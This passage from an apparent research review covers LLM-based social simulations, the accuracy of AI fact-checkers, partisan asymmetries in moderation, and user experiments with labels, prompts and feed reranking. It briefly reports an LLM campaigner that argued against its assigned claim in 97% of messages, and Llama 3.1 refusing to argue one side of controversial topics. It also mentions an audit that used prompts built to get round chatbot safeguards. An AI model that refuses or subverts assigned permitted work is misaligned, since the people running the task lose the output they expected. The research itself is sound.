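These measures reduced the damage, but none generally brought polarisation back down to its level in the same network without manipulators. Contrarian moderators usually did better than neutral ones during an attack, but without one they could increase polarisation by exposing users with moderate views to extreme posts.

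Raising everyone's activity had a notable effect, partly because only one user posts at each step of the simulation, so every extra post by an ordinary user takes a turn from someone else. For example, if 94 ordinary users have an activity of 0.1 and six manipulators have an activity of 1, the manipulators write 6 of every 15.4 posts, or 39%. If the platform raises ordinary users' activity to 0.4, the manipulators' share falls to about 14%. On a real platform the manipulators would lose no turns, although their posts would face more competition for space in the feed.

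The filter is the closest of the seven to automated demotion. It cuts the manipulators' reach by about half, so it is unsurprising that some of their effect remained. A stricter filter or a ban on the manipulators might do better, but the study tested neither. The filter also depends on how extreme a post's author is, not on whether the post is true. The users debated topics such as remote working and universal basic income, so the results concern polarisation and may not apply to false claims.

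### Opinions that drift without any intervention

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared each attack with a run on the same network without the attack. Nasim and Fay show why this comparison is necessary. They simulated 30 users, who each followed four others and rewrote a short statement of opinion every round. A language model played two campaigners, one for a claim and one against it, with equal budgets for sending messages. After the run, separate software rated every statement from −1 (full rejection) to 1 (full acceptance).

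The average opinion changed even in runs without campaigners, which Nasim and Fay call "baseline drift". Over 33 rounds, this drift ranged from −0.15 for the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism to +0.15 for the true claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child mortality. The starting opinions were the same for all eight claims, so the difference must come from how the model responds to each subject. When both campaigners were active on the MMR claim, drift made up about two fifths of the total change.

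Belief in the MMR claim would fall by 0.15 in this population without any fact-checks, so a researcher who added them and saw a fall of 0.2 might wrongly credit them with the whole change. Researchers can avoid this error by running the simulation twice with the same network, personas and starting opinions, once with the measure and once without, and reporting only the difference. Nasim and Fay did this for every condition.

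Opinions also became more alike. Their variance fell by 29–45% without any campaign, and the size of the fall was unrelated to the direction of the drift. In networks with two opposed communities, the variance between the communities fell by about a third to a half. A platform could therefore appear to be reducing polarisation when the simulated users were converging by themselves.

Nasim and Fay's campaigns reduced the variance further, whereas the manipulators in the other study increased it. This is probably because each campaigner sent everyone the same argument, while the manipulators pushed each camp further in the direction it already leaned.

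When the network was segregated, the campaign against the contested claim that economies can grow without raising carbon emissions had a weaker effect (−0.032, compared with −0.087 without segregation). One community mostly rejected the claim already, and the messages barely moved the other. The campaign in favour kept its effect because the sceptical community had more room to move. This difference between the campaigns depended on users' starting opinions, and there were more sceptics than believers at the outset. The result suggests that corrections are less effective when the people who need them are clustered together, but it comes from 30 users and one contested claim.

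### Are the simulated users too accurate and too agreeable?

Companies train chatbots to be accurate and pleasant, so a chatbot may be poor at simulating someone who shares a rumour out of anger or as a joke.

Several of Nasim and Fay's observations support this. Users drifted towards the truth on both false and well-supported claims. In a pilot, when the personas chose their own opening opinions, every one of them hedged and polarisation was zero, so the researchers had to assign opinions. The model assigned to campaign for the claim that MMR causes autism argued against it in 97% of its messages, typically opening with "I will not argue that MMR causes autism". When assigned the claim that 5G networks harm health, it argued for the claim in only 7% of messages. An experiment that assumed the campaigner was promoting its assigned claims would have recorded a failed disinformation campaign,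 even though the campaigner had rarely argued for them.

Nasim and Fay also cite work by Chuang and colleagues in which networks of language models tended to converge on scientifically accurate views unless the researchers added confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. The same group later compared simulated discussions with real ones on more than a hundred topics and found that the simulated participants converged too much.

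People also notice the difference in tone. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues showed 203 participants pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one written by a language model. Participants mistook the artificial discussion for the real one 39% of the time. Those who were best at telling them apart mentioned the artificial discussions' lack of sarcasm and humour, formal and polite language, and excessive agreement. Even convincing text is limited evidence that a simulation of misinformation is realistic, because language models can write a believable discussion even if they would not share the same posts as real users.

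Other evidence suggests that simulations with language models can overstate the spread of misinformation. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025) found that language models favour others with similar beliefs more strongly than people do, and that this increased the spread of misinformation among them. Countermeasures inspired by ideas such as accuracy prompts and contact between groups reduced the spread by up to 37%. Some of that reduction may have come from correcting a bias that is weaker in people.

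These two biases can coexist. A model's training data probably contains many refutations of the MMR claim, so the model will reject the claim whoever posts it. If a rumour began this morning, the training data contains no refutation of it, and a preference for like-minded sources could matter more. Nasim and Fay's results partly fit this explanation, since opinions drifted least on contested claims. Simulated users may therefore be most unrealistic on old, familiar falsehoods, which are convenient for experiments because most people agree that they are false.

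Choi and colleagues made the most direct comparison with people. They took three surveys with 1,571 respondents in total, gave language models each respondent's profile, and asked whether that person would believe and share particular false claims. The profiles covered demographics, attitudes, media habits and the people the respondent discussed such topics with. The table shows the correlation between belief and willingness to share, where 1 means that both rank respondents identically.

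| Survey | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Public health, United States | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Climate change, United States | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The simulated respondents shared what they believed and little else. Real people are less consistent. In research by Pennycook and Rand that Choi and colleagues cite, people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. If a label persuades a simulated user that a post is false, the user will almost certainly not share it, while a real user might share it anyway to amuse friends or support a political side. Simulated tests of labels or accuracy prompts therefore probably exaggerate how much a platform can reduce sharing by correcting beliefs.

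The simulated respondents' answers were also far too predictable. The profiles explained 58–86% of the variation in these answers, compared with 4–23% for real respondents. Most of the explained variation in the simulated answers came from attitudes and habits such as trust in science, political leaning and use of social media. Information about a person's contacts helped to predict what real respondents believed and shared, but added little or nothing for simulated ones.

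That last bias is the most troubling for a study of echo chambers because it concerns the influence of the group. It may be weaker in a simulation with a feed than in a survey, since the model reads what the user's contacts have posted instead of a list of their characteristics. Choi and colleagues did not test this. They did reorder and summarise the information in the prompt, but the distortions remained.

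More elaborate prompting can reduce other differences between simulated users and people. *LLMs are Introvert* (2025) found that simulated users differed from people in how they set goals and evaluated feedback. Prompts based on a psychological theory of how people process social information, together with a memory for emotions, made their attitudes and behaviour more human-like. But a researcher who adds emotion or confirmation bias to the prompt must choose how much to add, and that choice can determine how far a falsehood spreads, much as the choice of threshold did in the simpler models. Only data on real users can settle the right amount, which is one reason why Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue that *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

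## How accurately automated systems identify misinformation

Most of the simulations assume that the moderator identifies false posts without error. Real platforms have to rely on detectors, which miss some false posts and wrongly flag some accurate ones.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Accurate posts usually far outnumber false ones, so even a detector with a low error rate can flag more accurate posts than false ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 posts are false, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 95 of the 100 false posts and 495 of the 9,900 accurate ones, so only 16% of the 590 flagged posts are false.

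Few evaluations report both error rates for a recent model. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports both for the March 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, tested on claims rated by the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The model flagged 90.8% of the false or mostly false claims, but cleared only 65.7% of the true or mostly true ones. The last column of the table applies these rates to the same 10,000 posts.

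| Share of posts that are false | False posts flagged (95% detector) | Accurate posts flagged (95% detector) | Share of flags that are right (95% detector) | Share of flags that are right (GPT-5.4's rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 3% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% | 12% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% | 40% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% | 73% |

The last column probably overstates how often true posts would be wrongly flagged in an ordinary feed. PolitiFact picks claims that sound doubtful, so its true claims are harder to recognise as true than most ordinary posts, and the test included only 201 of them. The rates also depend on the cutoff the researchers chose, because the model scores how misleading a claim is and any claim scoring above the cutoff counts as flagged. A higher cutoff would produce fewer wrong flags but more misses. No cutoff would have cleanly separated true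 from false claims, at least for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which gave false claims an average score of 0.91 and true claims 0.73.

In the simulations, missing some misinformation reduces the benefit of moderation fairly little. In the model by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, a platform that missed a random 9% of stories would lose only about 9% of the benefit of removal. Wrongly flagging accurate posts is more serious, especially if the flags count towards a ban. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of accurate posts, a user who writes 100 accurate posts has an 88% chance of collecting at least three strikes, assuming errors are independent.

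Platforms can reduce this problem by checking only posts that are already under suspicion. They can also send flagged posts to a second checker. If that checker is also right 95% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's, the share of flags that are correct in the first example rises from 16% to 78%, while the share of false posts caught falls from 95% to 90%. Two language models trained on similar text will often make the same mistakes, so a human reviewer is likely to help more than a second model.

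### Old claims and fresh ones

Language models do best on claims that somebody has already checked. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 to rate more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims on a six-level scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the answers by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each rating equally. Random guessing would score at most about 0.17. Without help, the standard models scored between 0.1 and 0.3, and versions trained to reason at length did little better.

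Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50. Much of this gain may have come from finding the answer rather than working it out, since 46% of the model's responses linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Google's Gemini 2.0 models hardly ever cited a source and did worse with search than without it. When DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o scored 0.90. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right article was nearly always among those supplied, so the test mostly measured whether a model could match a claim to an existing fact-check. Such matching is useful against old rumours that keep returning, as hashes are against known videos.

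Automated systems cannot look up a fact-check of a new rumour, because none has been published yet. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 4,392 claims about news events of November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the claims and people checked them, so they may be tidier than real posts. Each model had to label a claim real, fake or ambiguous, using only evidence published up to a certain day. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, chose the correct final label for 47.6% of claims when given only evidence from at least three days before the event. This rose to 76.3% with evidence up to the day of the headline, and 77.3% with three more days of evidence. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, reached 82.1%.

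Most of the improvement had therefore come by the day of the headline, which is encouraging for a platform that needs to act quickly. However, the election rumours that Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied spread within hours, and the test tracks evidence only by the day, so *LiveFact* cannot show how good the evidence is within those first hours.

A second version of the test checked whether models would withhold judgement when the evidence was thin. The correct answer was "ambiguous" whenever the evidence could not settle the claim, as was the case for 84% of claims at the earliest date. GPT-5.2 answered correctly 80.7% of the time, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did so only 23.7% of the time because it kept giving firm verdicts. None of the 18 models beat the 84% that a program would score by always answering "ambiguous", although GPT-5.2 did identify some of the claims that the early evidence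 could settle.

Too much caution also makes a model less useful. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o was the most accurate of five models on 61,514 claims in several languages, but declined to classify 43% of them. A platform would have to leave those posts alone or pass them to human reviewers.

### Tests on real posts and videos

From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots about online claims just before publishing its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, while Gemini 3.1 Pro misidentified genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Some answers improved after Full Fact published its articles, and these often cited them. OpenAI objected that the charity had used a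 developer channel and provided links to posts instead of the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when it retested them. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

Other tests gave mixed results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false news claims more than 28% of the time in January, but it used only ten claims. NewsGuard's audit of the previous year, described in Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), included prompts designed to get round the chatbots' safeguards, so its rates are higher than ordinary questions would produce. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods in a later test of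 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. All of these tests concern false claims, so a chatbot that called everything false would pass them, even though a platform that used it as a moderator would remove every post, including accurate ones.

Moderation also involves long posts and videos that mix accurate and inaccurate statements. *RELIANCE* (2026) tested models on TikTok videos about reproductive health. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 84.2% accurate at identifying videos with inaccuracies, which the paper describes as too low for a model to act alone. Average scores can also hide which kinds of claims a model gets wrong. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) split chatbots' answers to questions about Japanese rumours into 1,913 claims. All six models they tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the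 question than on supporting details.

A moderator should also be consistent. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented old information as current, and in a few cases the answer changed from one day to the next. A moderation system this inconsistent could remove one user's post and leave up an identical post by another.

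### Differences between languages

The same model can detect misinformation well in one language and poorly in another. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) tested eight fairly small models on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. It measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores were higher in English, by 0.046 on average and by 0.116 and 0.130 for the two smallest models. One Llama model scored 0.523 in Arabic and 0.841 after the researchers applied a correction, so it seems to have contained much of the necessary information but failed to use it in Arabic.

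Misleading evidence widens the accuracy gap between languages. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) altered the evidence for 190 claims to make it misleading. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, fell from 80% to 17% in English, and losses were larger in languages with less training data. Translating Greek and Romanian claims into English removed much of the difference between languages. The result suggests a risk for systems that rely on web search, since people who spread a rumour can also fill the web with pages that support it.

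### Asking Grok whether a post is true

On X, users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and get a public answer. *@Grok Is This True?*, a 2026 preprint by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity did so 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites later figures from the same project, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of ratings for 188 posts and the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3%.

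By that measure Grok is nearly as good as a professional, but the measure mainly reflects how hard the posts were to judge, because a detector cannot agree reliably with experts who disagree among themselves. The two bots also gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6% of the posts both rated.

Wack and Warren studied a sample of 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. If those verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts that users doubt are false, a higher share than among posts overall, and a detector applied to them would fall in the bottom row of the table above. A platform that demoted every doubted post would then demote about as many accurate posts as false ones. The verdicts are uncertain, however. When Wack and Warren asked a Perplexity model to check a sample, it agreed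 with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found, in 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, that Grok answers quickly but few people see its answers. A post also stays in circulation after Grok replies to it, so Grok works more like a label that somebody has to request than like removal or demotion.

Grok's accuracy still depends partly on human work. During the first 40 days of the 2026 war between Iran and a US–Israeli coalition, Grok mentioned the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). In other replies it failed to recognise manipulated material. A chatbot might therefore become less accurate if a platform used it to replace fact-checkers.

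### When the camps disagree about what is false

Polarisation makes detection harder because the most widely shared political posts are often partly true. A post may give the correct crime figures for one city and imply that crime is rising everywhere. One camp will defend the figures and the other will attack the implication, so a detector that can only label the post "true" or "false" will favour one camp with either label.

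Of the posts Grok answered, it rated 20% "mixed". Its replies were also sometimes ambiguous. When two people sorted 100 of them into true, false, mixed and declined, they agreed on 84% overall and on 99% of those that both had sorted as true or false. Nearly all their disagreements were about whether a reply counted as "mixed". A platform that removes only completely false posts avoids many of these disputes, but leaves up the misleading posts that partisans may find most persuasive.

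A detector can also favour one side. DeVerna and colleagues found that GPT models with web search mostly cited sources with high reliability ratings but left-leaning audiences, even after they excluded PolitiFact. This could be a bias in the search, or reliable sources may have more left-leaning readers. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 readily wrote text criticising claims on controversial topics but often refused to write text supporting them. If a fact-checking system asks a model to argue both sides before it decides, such refusals leave the system with only the arguments against a claim.

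### How a neutral rule can sanction one camp more

A detector or policy can produce unequal results without being biased. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Twitter later suspended pro-Trump users 4.4 times as often as pro-Biden users. The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, so a policy that ignored politics and punished only such sharing could still have suspended them more often. Data from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023 showed similar differences in sharing.

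Professional fact-checkers may lean left and rate conservative sites unfairly, so Mosleh and colleagues also used ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople and from groups made up only of Republicans. Conservative users still shared more links to sites that these groups distrusted. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, reached a similar result with X's Community Notes, where a note needs support from users who usually disagree with each other. Of the posts that such notes marked as misleading, 2.3 times as many were by Republicans as by Democrats.

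These checks deal with the charge that experts are biased better than they deal with some other objections. Laypeople rated whole sites, so an accurate article on a distrusted site counted against the person who shared it, and raters may distrust a site simply because they don't know it. The Community Notes figure depends on which posts contributors choose to examine. A neutral policy could explain the gap in suspensions, but the data cannot show that Twitter's policy was neutral, and unequal treatment could have contributed to the gap along with unequal sharing.

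Even a detector with identical error rates for both camps gives each camp grounds for complaint. Suppose each camp writes 1,000 posts, with 8% false in one camp and 2% false in the other, and the detector is right 95% of the time.

| | Camp with 8% false posts | Camp with 2% false posts |
|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 76 | 19 |
| Accurate posts flagged | 46 | 49 |
| All flagged posts | 122 | 68 |
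| Share of flags that are wrong | 38% | 72% |

The first camp receives nearly twice as many flags and may suspect bias. In the second camp, most people whose posts are flagged have done nothing wrong. If the platform adjusted the cutoff for each camp until both received the same number of flags, it would judge identical posts differently according to their author's politics. A more accurate detector would reduce the wrong flags in both camps, but the ratio between their totals would widen, approaching four to one as the errors disappeared.

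## Experiments with social media users

Even a perfect misinformation detector would achieve little if partisans ignored its labels and prompts. To test how users respond, randomised experiments assign interventions to participants by chance. Many take place in online surveys and record which headlines people believe or say they would share. Others alter people's real feeds for days or months, but these mostly measure political attitudes rather than belief in false claims.

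### Warning labels for people who distrust fact-checkers

In the United States, Republicans trust fact-checkers less than Democrats do. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), the gap is wider among people who know more about the news, think more analytically and have better web skills. Better education alone would therefore probably not close the gap.

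*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in the United States. All participants judged a mix of true and false headlines. One group saw warnings on most of the false ones, and the other saw no warnings. Ten experiments measured belief in the headlines, and eleven measured willingness to share them.

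| Effect of warnings on false headlines | All participants | Those who distrusted fact-checkers most |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | −27.6% | −12.9% |
| Willingness to share | −24.7% | −16.7% |

These are relative changes, so if 40% of people believed a headline without a warning, about 29% would believe it with one, or 35% among the most distrustful.

Distrust of fact-checkers halved the effect of warnings on belief but reduced their effect on sharing by only about a third. The researchers suggest that people may worry about their reputation if others see them share a post that carries a warning, and that some Republicans say they distrust fact-checkers mainly to signal which side they are on. The smaller reduction for sharing helps a platform that wants to slow a false claim, because each reshare exposes more people. But participants answered alone in a survey. Among friends who all distrust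 fact-checkers, sharing a flagged post might improve a person's reputation.

Fact-check labels and links to related articles had no detectable effect on the sharing of false posts in Kenya and Nigeria. Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023), in *Battling the Coronavirus ‘Infodemic’ Among Social Media Users in Africa*, first tried 40 combinations of measures on 4,553 Facebook users, then tested the most promising ones on another 10,683. A chatbot on Facebook Messenger showed them real posts about COVID-19 and asked which they would share. The estimates were precise, so a small sample does not explain the lack of a detectable effect.

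General tips on spotting misinformation did better, reducing willingness to share false posts by 7.5%. Users in the comparison group were willing to share about 44% of the false posts they saw, so this is a drop of about three posts in every hundred. The tips worked best for people with little digital or scientific knowledge. The African and American experiments differed in topic, population and design, so it is unclear why labels worked in one and not the other.

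Labels can also make unlabelled posts more believable, which is the implied truth effect that Acemoglu and colleagues built into their model. Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear and colleagues reported in 2020 that warnings on some false headlines increased the perceived accuracy of headlines without warnings. How much this matters depends on the share of false posts the platform labels. Suppose people see every false post equally often and would believe each one equally without labels, and a label reduces belief by 27.6%. If the platform labels 80% of false posts, belief in the rest would have to more than double to cancel the benefit, but if it labels only 10%, a rise of about 3% would be enough. Martel and Rand tested something close to the 80% case, while a platform facing a stream of new rumours may be closer to the 10% case.

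### Accuracy prompts and the dispute over conservatives

Accuracy prompts remind people to consider whether a post is true, and they do not need a detector because the platform can show everyone the same prompt. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined all 20 relevant experiments their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 10% compared with the control groups. The analysis avoids selecting only the group's successful experiments, but it leaves out work by other teams. In the African study, a similar prompt reduced false sharing by 4.5%.

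Researchers disagreed about whether accuracy prompts affect American conservatives. The two sides settled part of the dispute through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024) combined 21 studies with 27,828 participants and analysed them in 70 ways. In all 70, prompts improved conservatives' sharing discernment, the difference between their willingness to share true and false headlines.

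The remaining disagreement is about whether prompts work less well for Republicans than for Democrats. They worked less well for Republicans when the prompt asked people to judge the accuracy of a single headline. Pennycook thinks any general difference is too small to detect easily. Prompts therefore seem to have some effect on conservatives. It is less clear whether they work on the most committed partisans, since a party label covers both mild supporters and people who hear only from their own side.

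In most of these tests, participants also answer questions about headlines soon after seeing the prompt, whereas a platform would repeat it for months and users might learn to click past it. The simulation by Bak-Coleman and colleagues assumes that a nudge never wears off. Testing that assumption would require showing the prompt to the same people repeatedly and tracking what they share.

### Fact-checks written by AI

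A language model can write a verdict on every doubtful post, which human fact-checkers cannot do. In an early test with discouraging results, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 20 true and 20 false political headlines. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some saw human fact-checks, and a control group saw neither.

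ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave no clear verdict on the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labelling three true and four false and giving no clear verdict on the other 13. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who had to view ChatGPT's fact-checks and the control group.

| Headline and verdict | Belief | Willingness to share |
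|---|---|---|
| False, called false | No significant change | No significant change |
| False, ChatGPT unsure | +9.1 | +9.8 |
| True, called true | No significant change | +11.1 |
| True, ChatGPT unsure | No significant change | No significant change |
| True, called false | −12.8 | No significant change |

ChatGPT's mistaken verdicts made people doubt accurate news, and its expressions of uncertainty made them more likely to believe false headlines. The AI fact-checks did not improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and in false headlines by 18 points, mostly because people became more willing to believe the true ones. ChatGPT was unsure about most of the true headlines, so it could hardly produce that benefit. The study is therefore stronger evidence about a weak fact-checker than about people's reluctance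 to trust AI. PsyPost quotes DeVerna calling the version of ChatGPT used in the study outdated.

Newer experiments have been more encouraging. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand) tested AI fact-checks on 1,592 Americans. According to a University of Pittsburgh summary, the checks affected the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when participants knew Grok had written them. Perplexity's fact-checks did not cause the same split, so partisans may judge an AI fact-checker partly by who owns it.

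Partisans can accept AI corrections even when the falsehood comes from their own side. LSE USAPP (2025), a politics blog at the London School of Economics, describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans used a simulated social media feed, and concludes that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with misinformation from other Republicans. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) similarly found that AI credibility scores reduced partisan bias in how 1,000 people judged political news, and influenced them more than likes and shares did. However, *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites a 2020 experiment in which warnings from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than warnings from AI did. Attitudes to AI labels may have changed since then, or the labels may have improved.

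Longer exchanges can change firmly held beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations in which an AI model discussed a conspiracy theory with someone who believed it. In a controlled study of 903 people, the conversations reduced belief by 10.1 points among both Democrats and Republicans, with a margin of error of about four points for each party. In the paper's other study, Republicans' beliefs fell 4.8 points less than Democrats'. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) reports a lasting change on a question that sharply divides the parties.

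These results are good evidence that partisans accept some factual corrections. However, a participant who agrees to talk with an AI gives it far more attention than a user gives a note while scrolling past a post. People may also come to depend on the AI's help. In a small study by the MIT Media Lab, 67 people judged news items over four weeks and were 21% more accurate when a chatbot assisted them. They did not necessarily get better at judging news by themselves, and the lab reports that some got worse the more they used the chatbot.

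### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics run experiments on consenting users around the 2020 US presidential election. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. The switch had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

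A second experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023) reports that these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. Guess and colleagues again found no detectable change in beliefs or opinions. A third experiment showed people less content from sources that shared their politics, and the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* also reports no change in attitudes.

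The reshare experiment is the most relevant to moderation. It shows that a platform can substantially reduce exposure to unreliable sources without identifying false posts, although doing so also removes a great deal of accurate news. The lack of any effect on attitudes is harder to interpret. Exposure to misinformation is concentrated in a small group of users, so an average over all users can hide a large effect on that group. If 5% of users saw nearly all the misinformation and a measure changed their opinions by ten points, the overall average would move by only half a point.

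Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues also questioned whether Facebook's standard feed was a fair comparison. They argued in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election, which reduced untrustworthy news in the standard feed. The chronological feed may therefore have looked worse than it would have at an ordinary time. Guess and colleagues stood by their findings, which compare the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was running at the time.

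The criticism weakens the conclusion that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from unreliable sources. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, because the groups still saw very different amounts of untrustworthy content and their opinions did not measurably diverge. If the critics are right, the emergency measures are evidence that changing an algorithm can reduce exposure to misinformation.

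A more recent experiment suggests another reason why switching off an algorithm might change nothing. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 4,965 American users of X were paid to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

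The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, who they still followed after it was turned off. An experiment that only removes an algorithm can therefore miss its lasting effects. Demotion might also be less effective if it began after users had followed the sources of false posts, because those posts would still reach them in a chronological feed. Affective polarisation did not change in either direction.

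### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Switching to a chronological feed affects all posts, including useful ones. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead targeted hostile political posts in an experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They did this without the platform's cooperation by having participants install a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a language model. The model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, and biased evaluation of politicised facts. Posts with at least four of the features counted as hostile.

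In an experiment reported in a 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 participants use their normal feed for three days and an altered one for seven. In one part, they moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. Participants then rated the opposing party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale than the control group did (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1). In the other part, extra hostile posts made ratings 2.5 points colder. The effects did not differ detectably between the parties, and reposting did not change significantly.

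*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects last. A browser extension altered the feeds of desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months, from before the 2024 election until early 2025. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to their normal feed or to one of five alternatives. Across the five alternatives combined, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of the other party fell by about 1.5 points.

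Two of the five alternatives reduced polarisation significantly on their own. One promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added posts from 95 credible and politically diverse news sources. The added news did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news. It also made their experience of the platforms slightly worse, perhaps because it displaced posts from accounts they had chosen to follow.

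| Experiment | Users | Change to the feed | Length of change | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | Algorithm on or off | About 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | About 2 points in the other party's rating |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | About 1.5 points in the gap between parties |

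The reductions are small, but even treatments designed to reduce partisan hostility have little lasting effect. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) reviewed 77 such treatments from 25 studies. The average effect was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and it faded within two weeks. *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity* (Keskintürk, 2025) quotes their conclusion that these treatments are not a scalable solution by themselves. *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (Olson, 2025) reports Holliday and colleagues' view that real dialogue works best but is difficult to provide on a large scale.

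A platform can keep a feed change running, which is an advantage over a single treatment. Stray and colleagues argue that six months is long enough for users to adjust, so the effect should last as long as the new ranking does. Even so, a platform using this approach to make people more receptive to corrections would have only a very small change in hostility to build on.

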